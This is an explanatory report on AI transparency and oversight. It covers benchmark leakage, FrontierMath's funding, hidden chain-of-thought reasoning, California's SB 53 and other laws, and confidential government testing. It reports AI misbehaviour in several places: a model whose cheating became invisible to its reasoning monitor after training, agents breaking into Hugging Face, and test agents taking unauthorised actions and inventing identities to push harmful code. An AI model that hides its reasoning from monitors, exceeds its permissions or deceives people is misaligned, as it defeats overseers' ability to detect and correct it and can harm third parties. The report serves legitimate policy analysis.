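Private test material can leak too. An evaluator normally has to send the questions to the developer's own servers to test a model that runs there. Terminal-Bench, a test of AI agents, keeps some of its grading rules out of the instructions. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro stated what appeared to be hidden rules while working on 9 of 63 tasks, while its predecessor did so on 1 of 63. In a music task, Kimi K3.1 Pro listed the exact ranges that the hidden test allowed for four voices. A music textbook would give similar ranges, so this example is weaker evidence of a leak than the difference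 between the two models.

Evaluators can replace old questions with new ones and publish the old ones so that outsiders can check them. They could also publish a hash of each question in advance, as Anthropic does for software flaws, to prove later that they had not changed it. But good questions are expensive to write, and AI companies are among the few organisations willing to pay for them.

### The FrontierMath dispute

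Epoch AI, a research group, created FrontierMath to test models on very hard mathematics problems they could not have seen in training. On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, when the previous best was 2%. According to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, OpenAI's funding of the test was not public before that day, and Epoch had not actively told the mathematicians who wrote the problems about it.

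The bigger revelation came in January 2025, when it emerged that OpenAI also had many of the problems and solutions. Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*, covered the backlash for Fortune. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms:

- OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them.
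- It had the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising. For those, OpenAI would receive only the problems.
- Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.
- Epoch had also needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement.

OpenAI said it had not used the problems to guide o3's development, and it had a verbal agreement with Epoch not to train on them, but outsiders could verify neither. Epoch had not yet confirmed the 25% score itself, as its lead mathematician acknowledged in a comment quoted in the economist Paul Romer's *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch admitted that the group "should have pushed harder" to be open about the partnership, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math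 benchmark before setting record with o3*.

A developer can benefit from holding a private test even if it never trains on the questions. A participant in the online discussion *Broader implications of the FrontierMath debacle* pointed out that a company that can run the test at any time can see which changes to its model raise the score.

FrontierMath's problems were therefore hidden from the public but available to a company whose models they tested. Withholding 50 solutions from OpenAI offered better protection, but they were not ready when the company announced its result. Epoch could have named its sponsor and described the company's access from the start without publishing any problems. Although FrontierMath tests mathematics rather than safety, a safety evaluator that relies on a developer's funding could end up in the same position.

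### Why OpenAI hid its models' reasoning

Models' written reasoning raises a similar problem. Many models now work through a task in writing before they answer. This text, called the chain of thought, can reveal things the answer does not, such as a plan to cheat. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes monitoring the chain of thought as potentially far more effective than monitoring only a model's actions and final answers.

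When OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, it hid the raw reasoning from users and showed them a summary written by a model. OpenAI explained in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that it wanted to be able to monitor the reasoning, for instance for signs that a model was manipulating a user. It said this required the model to be free to express its thoughts "in unaltered form", so OpenAI could not train the reasoning to follow its policies or please users, and it did not want users to see reasoning without that training. It also cited user experience and "competitive advantage", and acknowledged that hiding the reasoning had disadvantages.

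Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took the competitive reason to mean that OpenAI did not want others to train models on its reasoning text. Willison, who builds software with language models, called the decision "a big step backwards" because it hid key details of how a model had handled a prompt. As with GPT-4, OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons for withholding information.

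### How an audience can make reasoning less informative

If users can see a model's raw reasoning, they may complain about offensive or alarming passages and journalists may quote them, which gives the developer a reason to train the model not to write such things. The model may then stop writing about bad behaviour without stopping the behaviour, and the developer loses a warning sign. But showing users the reasoning does not require a developer to train on their reactions. OpenAI could have displayed the raw text and ignored complaints. The monitoring argument for hiding reasoning therefore depends on whether a developer would resist the pressure.

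OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers penalised a model during training whenever a monitor found signs of cheating in its reasoning. The model cheated less often, but the monitor missed almost all of the cheating that remained. OpenAI advised developers not to put strong pressure of this kind on a model's reasoning. It also noted that a separate model could write a version of the reasoning suitable for users, leaving the original unchanged.

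Hiding the text from users removes only one source of pressure. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that training a model to give more pleasing answers may also change its reasoning, because some of the same weights can produce both. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, both OpenAI and Anthropic also mistakenly let automated graders see models' reasoning during some of their training.

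Anthropic at first made the opposite choice, showing users the raw reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) argued that this would help users check answers, and noted that contradictions between reasoning and answers had helped Anthropic's researchers identify possible deception. It also warned that attackers might learn from the reasoning and, more speculatively, that models might hide some thoughts if they learned in training that others would see them.

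### What users can see now

Anthropic soon moved closer to OpenAI's policy. For its Claude 4 models, it provided summaries of their reasoning, and customers who needed the full text had to contact its sales team, according to Anthropic's *Extended thinking*. Its current documentation, *Thinking*, states that no setting returns the raw reasoning. Newer models return a summary only if the customer asks for one.

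OpenAI also provides summaries on request, according to its *Reasoning models*, and Google's *Gemini thinking* describes summaries of its models' "raw thoughts". Drew reported in *Will Chains of Thought Stay Readable for Long?* that Google's users objected when it stopped showing the full text. People who run an open-weight model, however, can read everything it produces. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains how to work with raw reasoning, which OpenAI's open model provides but its hosted models do not.

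Critics are not satisfied with summaries of a model's reasoning. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* points out that outsiders have few ways to check whether a summary matches the full reasoning. McCanna, in *The text in Claude Code’s extended thinking*, complains that customers cannot get a true record of the reasoning behind their own agent's actions. Mozilla.ai, which is building an open alternative, argues in *How Frontier Labs Are Building Subtle Developer Lock-In* that hidden reasoning makes it harder to switch suppliers, because customers can't transfer that reasoning to another company's model.

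Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, accept that developers have legitimate reasons to withhold the raw text of a model's reasoning. Rivals could train on it, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. They propose showing it to qualified third parties instead. These readers would probably put less pressure on a developer to tidy up the reasoning than millions of users would.

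Hiding the reasoning has not been enough to keep it informative. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed "a substantial decrease" in how well people could monitor GPT-6 Astra through its reasoning, compared with earlier models. Davies and Bearman want developers to publish regular measurements, such as how readable the reasoning is and how much it helps a monitor catch harmful behaviour. These would let outsiders follow the trend without seeing the reasoning itself.

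Developers could also train towards these scores, for example by making the reasoning easier to read but no more accurate. Davies and Bearman do not prescribe particular tests, partly to make such gaming harder. But if each developer chooses its own tests, outsiders will find it hard to compare the results.

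## What must developers publish by law, and what may they withhold?

Until 2026, frontier developers in the United States mostly decided for themselves what to publish about the safety of their models. California changed this with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025 and which took effect in January 2026. A year before signing it, he had vetoed a stricter bill and commissioned the California report, which recommended an approach that Bommasani and colleagues call "trust but verify". SB 53 follows that approach by letting companies design their own precautions but requiring them to disclose what they are.

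### Whom SB 53 covers

The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting any later retraining. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

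Outsiders can't easily tell which models pass the threshold, because many developers no longer publish their computing power. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI tracked only three models above it: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. These are estimates, and the true number may be higher. By January 2027 and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions. It must consider whether people outside a company could verify that the law covers that company.

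SB 53 is about catastrophes. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
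- escaped the control of its developer or user.

Critics quoted by CalMatters (2025) object that SB 53 leaves out disinformation, environmental damage and discrimination. A developer can therefore comply with the law without disclosing anything about these harms.

### What the public gets to read

A large frontier developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and follow it. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten matters, including identifying dangerous abilities in a model, addressing them, using outside evaluators and protecting unreleased weights from theft. It must also cover the risks of internal deployment, such as a model getting around the company's oversight. The company must review the framework every year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

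A California Assembly analysis noted that the bill sets no particular standards for these documents. Developers must explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, but the law does not specify how well they must manage them. Because a company breaks the law if it departs from its own framework, it has a reason to promise little and word its promises loosely. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) nevertheless considers mandatory transparency the right starting point, because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

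The other public document is a report released with each new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must include basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much third-party evaluators were involved. Developers can put all this in a system card.

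A summary may leave out most of what a critic would need. One analyst could not tell from OpenAI's published tests whether o1-preview was "high risk", and would have no right under SB 53 to see the test questions or the scoring.

### What goes only to the state

Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Four kinds of event count as critical safety incidents:

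- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

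This definition leaves out many near misses. A developer need not report the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident if the theft has not yet led to anyone being hurt. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 are not known to have injured anyone, so OpenAI would have had to report the break-in only if it fitted the last description.

Large developers must also send the Office a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from internal deployment. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and tells the Office about. The law does not specify how often developers must make these assessments. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes the confidential channel for the incident reports and these summaries.

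SB 53 exempts both kinds of document from California's public records law, so neither is open to the public. Officials can pass an incident report to lawmakers, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first weigh the risks to trade secrets and security. From January 2027, the Office must produce a yearly summary of incidents with the details combined and the names removed. Readers may learn from it that incidents are becoming more common, but not which companies had them.

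### Whistleblowers and penalties

Employees often know what a company's report leaves out. SB 53 protects those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or breaking the disclosure rules.

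The company may not punish safety staff for speaking up or use a contract to silence them. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. These protections do not cover disclosures to journalists. Engineers outside the safety teams must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

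Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and a much smaller share for the leading developers. A company can incur a penalty for failing to publish a required document or report an incident, for breaking its own framework, or for making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable at the time. Only large developers face these penalties, although smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties.

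### What a developer may black out

SB 53 lets developers redact the documents they publish where this is "necessary to protect" any of the following:

- the company's "trade secrets"
- the company's "cybersecurity"
- "public safety"
- "the national security of the United States".

Developers may also redact whatever they must "to comply with any federal or state law". Whatever the reason for a redaction, the published version must "describe the character and justification of the redaction" as far as that reason allows, and the developer must keep the unredacted text for five years.

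How much readers learn from this record depends on its wording. Suppose a developer writes in its framework that its monitoring system catches most attempts at sabotage by AI agents but misses those spread over several programs, then removes the second half of the sentence. If the company explains that it cut a description of attacks the monitor misses, because the description would help an attacker, readers will know that the monitor has a weakness. They won't know this if the company writes only that it removed sensitive details of its monitoring. The law doesn't specify which explanation is good enough.

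California's SB 53 does not require anyone to check developers' redactions. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) compared four state bills and found that only California's gave the attorney general no right to request the unredacted text. The enacted law did not add that right. An attorney general who suspected an improper redaction would have to open an investigation or sue.

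A developer can also avoid the record altogether, because it has to explain only the passages it wrote and then removed. If it describes its monitoring in one general sentence from the start, it has no redaction to explain.

### How implementation stands

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to putting California's SB 53 into practice. Ziosi and colleagues treat several basic choices as still open: which companies the law should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. They defend SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws, but they think California still needs better ways to evaluate models, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to AI that fully automates AI research.

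The guide's contributors have close ties to the organizations it concerns. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the Office of Emergency Services, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI.

Eight days later Newsom proposed going much further. His administration recommends that the state itself set baseline safety standards, require independent testing, widen incident reporting and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown of a model (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The legislature has not passed these recommendations. Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that California bills usually take effect the January after they pass, so an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would apply from 2028. To take effect sooner, a bill generally needs a two-thirds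 vote or a special route such as the budget.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025. Legislators then rewrote it largely to match the wording of California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois enacted a law, SB 315, in 2026. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The AI Act's duties for these models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026.

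| | Public | Regulator alone | What may be blacked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Safety framework; report at each release | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal deployment | Trade secrets; matters of cybersecurity, public safety or national security; whatever another law protects |
| New York, RAISE Act | Safety framework; whether outside evaluators took part | Incident reports, normally within 72 hours; quarterly summaries of risk from internal deployment | Sensitive commercial information, among other things |
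| Illinois, SB 315 | Safety framework | Incident reports, normally within 15 days | Sensitive commercial information, among other things |
| EU code of practice | Summaries of the framework and of the report on each model, if needed to assess or reduce serious risks | Full framework and full report on each model; incident reports within 2 to 15 days | Sensitive commercial information; details that would weaken safeguards |

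The EU and California differ mainly in who can read the redacted text. In the EU, the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, receives the full documents, so a redaction hides information only from the public. In California, a redaction usually hides information from the state as well. But Californians are entitled to the framework itself, while the European public may get only a summary, or nothing if the company judges that publication would not help with the risks.

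According to CSIS, Illinois law requires large developers to have an outside evaluation, while the law in California and New York only requires them to disclose whether they used one.

### Could federal law override the states?

No federal statute overrides these state laws as of early December 2026. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) describes how the Trump administration has tried to weaken them in other ways. In December 2025 an executive order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and cut off some federal broadband money to states whose AI laws the administration considered "onerous". In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would displace conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act.

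The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither a president nor an agency can cancel a state law in this way. Courts could have tested that argument in Colorado, where both the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI had sued over the state's act. But the state replaced the act with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled.

Congress clearly could override the states. In June 2026 two House members, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, circulated a draft that would have done so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill they introduced on 23 July, the FRONTIER Act, would set national rules for transparency, audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced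 AI* (2026). It would also bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in those areas, the same ones that SB 53 and its imitators regulate.

In November Trahan proposed instead that state laws should survive if they protect people more than the federal one. Democrats take control of the House in January, and Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill is being rewritten along these lines. Someone would then have to decide which laws are "more protective", which would be hard if a state required developers to publish more but also let them redact more.

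### When safety facts are trade secrets

Hattingh worries most about trade secrecy as a ground for redaction, because almost any information can qualify if a company keeps it secret and the secrecy gives it commercial value. Besides weights and algorithms, this can include a training method, a list of approaches that failed, or even the fact that the company has achieved a certain ability.

Information that outsiders need to judge a danger can meet the same standard. Hattingh imagines a developer with a new and very efficient way of testing models, which a competitor could copy if it knew the basic idea. The developer could black out the whole procedure and still comply with the law, and the public would have to accept the results without knowing how the developer got them.

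Companies can also claim trade secret protection for too much. It is often unclear whether information is legally a trade secret until a court decides, so a company that wants to hide something embarrassing can usually find an argument for withholding it. Even a weak argument can succeed if no one is responsible for challenging it.

Hattingh proposes two changes. The first would stop developers from withholding a fact as a trade secret if the public needs it to be reasonably informed about a catastrophic risk, though they could still withhold it to protect public safety or national security. The second would require developers to send their redactions to the attorney general, who could contest them after hearing the developer's side. American rules on hazardous chemicals already let the government challenge secrecy claims in this way, and let members of the public request a challenge.

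Delaying these changes could make them harder. The Takings Clause of the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property without compensation, and courts treat trade secrets as property. A company challenging a disclosure law under this clause is much more likely to win if it had a "reasonable investment-backed expectation" that its information would stay secret.

The leading case, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto*, concerned pesticide data that Monsanto had given to a federal agency. The Supreme Court protected the data that Monsanto submitted while the law promised confidentiality, but not the data it submitted after a change in the law removed that promise. In 2002 a federal appeals court went further and stopped Massachusetts from publishing the ingredients of tobacco products. The court found that tobacco companies could reasonably expect secrecy, even without a promise, because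 American law had traditionally let them keep their ingredients secret.

Hattingh fears that laws like SB 53 will create a similar tradition for AI. If states let developers withhold all trade secrets for several years, even those important to safety, developers could later argue that they had invested expecting to keep them secret.

The risk is real, but the Monsanto case suggests a limit to it. A state that announced a stricter rule in advance would have a stronger legal position on secrets that companies developed afterwards. Because AI models go out of date within a year, those newer secrets might soon include most of the ones that matter. SB 53 also records the legislature's view that further laws may be needed, which makes it harder for a company to claim that it expected the rules to stay the same. A state could reduce the risk further by making disclosure a condition of some benefit,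 such as protection from certain lawsuits, or by paying compensation.

### Can the state make a company speak?

The First Amendment restricts laws that force people to speak as well as laws that silence them. Courts are most lenient when a law requires a business to state plain, uncontroversial facts about its own product. Hattingh expects courts to uphold AI safety laws if they require only factual commercial information reasonably related to safety.

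A company could reply that catastrophic risk is not a plain fact. In 2024 a federal appeals court sided with Musk's social media company, X, against a California law that required platforms to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. The court thought the law probably forced companies to take positions on contested political questions. Experts disagree just as strongly about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. But SB 53 lets each developer judge the danger for itself, and mostly requires it to disclose what it does in response.

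The challenge to another California law, AB 2013, raises both the free-speech and the trade-secret objections. Since January 2026, the law has required developers of generative AI to post documentation about their training data on their websites, according to the official summary in the California Legislature's *SB 53*. It applies to systems released since the start of 2022. xAI sued at the end of December 2025, arguing that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation and forces it to speak. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law during the case but did not make a final decision on either argument.

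AB 2013 has no exception for trade secrets, so a win for xAI on that point would not necessarily endanger SB 53. It would do more damage to Hattingh's proposal, which would make developers publish some secrets that SB 53 now lets them withhold.

### When should disclosure fall due?

SB 53 requires its most detailed public report when a developer releases a model. This timing is convenient because developers already test their models and write system cards at release, and customers can read the report before they rely on the model.

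Developers are usually in a hurry to release their models. If a model cannot go on sale until a document is ready, the company will pressure its staff to finish it on time, even if the work is poor. Safety researchers may have to drop more useful work to help.

A duty to report at release may also come too late. By then a company has often used the model internally for weeks or months, and someone could already have stolen the weights. If the main danger comes from AI systems working inside the company on its own code and next models, the release date has little to do with when the danger begins. Under such a rule, a model that the company never releases needs no public report, even if it is far more capable than anything on the market. Heavy reporting requirements at release could even encourage companies to keep their best models internal, where outsiders see less of them.

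Lawmakers could instead require the report before internal deployment. This would make the rush worse, because waiting for the report would delay the company's own research. Developers also train and update their models continually, so it is hard to say when internal use of a new one starts. And they would strongly resist announcing each model to their rivals months before selling it.

Reporting on a fixed calendar avoids most of these problems. Suppose a company starts using a model internally on 1 February and releases it on 1 August. The public would wait six months for a report due at release, but only two months for one due at the end of each quarter. With quarterly deadlines, no product launch depends on the report. A law could limit the burden by covering only unreleased models that are clearly more capable than the public ones and have been in use for some time.

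With quarterly reports, people must judge a new model partly by the evidence about the last one. That is acceptable if models improve gradually and the company's safeguards are strong enough for the models it may build in the next six months or so. If progress doubled in speed, a quarterly report would cover as much change as a half-yearly one does now, so reports would have to be more frequent.

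### What to disclose about internal deployment

SB 53 already uses a quarterly schedule for internal deployment, but only for confidential summaries, and it does not say what they must contain. Charnock and colleagues found the same gap in the EU's code. To fill it, they drew up a list of questions for developers to answer about models that do sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research, generating training data or testing other models. The list covers these models even if the public can use them too. The table gives an example from each of its four categories:

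| Category | Example of a disclosure | Benefit | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilities | How internal models differ from public ones | Shows how fast AI is advancing inside the company | Rivals may speed up in response |
| Use | What share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews | Shows how far an error or sabotage could spread | Reveals how the company works; may bring bad publicity |
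| Safeguards | Whether the company has tried to make a model fool its monitors | Lets experts find weak points | Helps attackers, or the models themselves, evade the safeguards |
| Governance | Which internal uses the company forbids | Shows whether it has considered the main dangers | Companies may examine themselves less closely, or point to rivals with weaker rules |

Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks by publishing a general account and giving the details to regulators or third-party evaluators. For example, a company could tell a regulator at once that an internal model belongs to a new family, and tell the public after a short delay. It could also publish how its use of computing power is changing without giving the amounts. If even that might provoke a race, they would have the company keep the information confidential.

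If companies won't answer every question, four should come first:

- Which worrying kinds of behaviour does the company watch for, and what will it do if it sees them?
- How do its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to the training of its frontier models does a human expert review, and how?

The last question goes furthest beyond current law. Under SB 53, a developer's safety framework can state that experts review important changes without disclosing how many changes they don't review. If developers published the percentage that experts review, outsiders could see from one report to the next whether people were handing more of the work to AI. But the percentage would reveal little about the quality of the reviews, since a reviewer who approves a thousand changes a day still counts as a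 human expert. That is presumably why the question also asks how the experts review changes.

Charnock and colleagues want a new report every 90 days, or sooner if the company's internal use of AI changes significantly. They accept that nobody has yet defined a significant change and that the company itself would have to notice one. One proposal they discuss would require an update whenever something undermines the company's last published argument that its models are safe. If nothing had changed, the company could confirm the old argument. This would save work, but a company could delay a report by deciding that a new ability did not affect its argument.

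Outsiders would find it hard to catch a false answer about an internal model, but Charnock and colleagues believe that developers have little incentive to mislead because a written record could be used against them later. SB 53 limits that threat. The attorney general would have to discover the falsehood and show that the statement was not a reasonable one made in good faith, and could win no more than $1 million for each violation.

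## Is it enough to tell governments in confidence?

Under SB 53, California officials receive incident reports that the public never sees. Confidential reports let a government act on dangerous details without spreading them. If a test shows that a model can guide a novice through a step in making a pathogen, the developer can give officials the full transcript. The officials can then warn companies that sell synthetic DNA or press the developer to fix the model before release.

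Confidentiality also keeps the news from competitors. In Ding's model of safety warnings, adding a confidential channel led more laboratories to report dangers and made rivals less likely to speed up. Anthropic and OpenAI used such a channel when they told the US government about weaknesses in cryptography before telling the public.

Developers may show a government more than they would show anyone else. Anthropic let American and British government testers test its safeguards before they went live. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the testers also saw internal security information, and that Anthropic changed its defences because of what they found.

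### What a government needs

Telling a government makes people safer only if the government can do something useful with the information. It needs four things:

- Expertise: officials must be able to tell a real danger from a badly designed test.
- Secure handling: the details must not leak or fall to hackers.
- Power to act: if a developer can ignore the government's findings, it will fix only what it already wanted to fix.
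- Someone who checks the government: legislators, judges or inspectors must be able to find out what officials did with a warning.

The last is easy to neglect because neither the developer nor the agency has much reason to want it. Confidentiality lets the developer avoid bad publicity and lets the agency avoid blame if it misses a danger or does nothing about one.

### The reporting duty of 2023

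In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of the most powerful models to report to the federal government. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The order covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold California later adopted, or a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The order's text is in AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

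Companies had to report their training plans, who held the model weights and how the companies protected them. They also had to submit the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour, and describe what they had done to make the model safer. The reports went to the Commerce Department, which proposed in September 2024 to collect them every quarter but never finished the rule.

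The government did not publish the reports, so outsiders don't know which companies filed them or how officials responded. Companies may have had few test results to report, since the three models that Epoch AI later estimated to be above the threshold all came out after January 2025. However, the duty also covered models still in training.

President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This ended the federal duty to report, so developers could now withhold their test results from the government.

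### Testing by agreement

Voluntary testing continued after the repeal. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give NIST, the US standards agency, access to their major models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency and left out some frontier developers.

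The NIST unit that does the testing is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply a version of a model with safeguards reduced or removed, which shows what the model could do for someone who got past them. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified facilities.

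These arrangements give the government expertise and secure handling of information, but little power. NIST describes the resulting product improvements as voluntary, so CAISI can tell a developer about a danger but cannot order the developer to fix it.

Other parts of the government have shown that they can compel a company to act. In June 2026 the US government restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which cut off foreign users. Later that month, *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model* (Moon, 2026) reported that Anthropic was restoring access for selected organisations after officials agreed.

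### The unpublished framework

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It told agencies to design a voluntary review of new models, which works as follows:

1. A developer asks whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using a classified test of the model's hacking abilities.
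2. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with "trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, which get early access so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The order forbids agencies from turning this into a compulsory licence. The Congressional Research Service warns that a voluntary scheme will leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short. A test of hacking ability also won't show whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

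The White House finished its AI framework in August but shared the details only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Some of the contents leaked. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and does not clearly define either term. Models under review must stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them.

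Leaving open models out of pre-release review makes little sense for safety. A developer cannot recall published weights, so a review could prevent misuse of an open model only in the weeks before its release.

Semafor reported on 9 September that the administration had declined to make the framework public (Ruberry, 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*). More than two dozen organisations from the left and the right had just asked for its release (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). The non-profit Protect Democracy had sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act on 1 September. Protect Democracy and the administration reached an agreement that month, but the administration then refused to hand over key documents (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

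The order classifies the hacking test and the threshold for covered models, but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean the government would broadcast them (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The government has good reasons to hide the test, because developers could train towards it and foreign governments could learn what American agencies look for. It is harder to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing who runs the review, how a company can dispute a decision or how officials choose trusted partners.

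### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that the accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. The accord also mentions possible future laws.

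The accord is voluntary and relies mainly on companies to police themselves. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility for safety, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it only "a start".

Ten days later the administration seemed to go further when its new AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). Congress has not passed a law requiring such reports, so it is unclear what would happen to a developer that refused.

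### Anthropic and the British institute

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, is the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models, but it depends on developers to provide them. On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting the institute test it first. The Financial Times reported that no developer had previously withheld a major model from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Comparable American organisations got access.

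Anthropic gave no public reason for leaving the institute out. It said it had limited Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations because the model can do sensitive work in cybersecurity and biology that others could misuse, and that it was working to expand access. But the institute had tested the previous model, Mythos 5, while that was also restricted to American organisations, so the restriction alone does not explain the change.

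The British government avoided criticising Anthropic in public. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said the institute still worked closely with the company and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. In private, officials feared that American developers were becoming protectionist and falling into line with the Trump administration.

In August the institute reported 19 unauthorised actions by AI agents during 122 runs of its cybersecurity tests, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In one case an agent submitted harmful code to a real open-source program and made up identities to win over the maintainer, who rejected the code. The institute had deliberately turned off safeguards and allowed internet access. Anthropic then paused some outside cybersecurity tests and tightened its controls.

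The other explanation is political. Stan (2026) reported in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* that in September the White House asked both companies to keep new models from British testers until American officials had checked them. Mythos 5.1 came out on 1 September, so the request may have come too late to explain Anthropic's decision. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that by 25 September Anthropic had declined to submit a second model.

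The White House reversed its request in October, after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Narayan was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models, but said a country that relies on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

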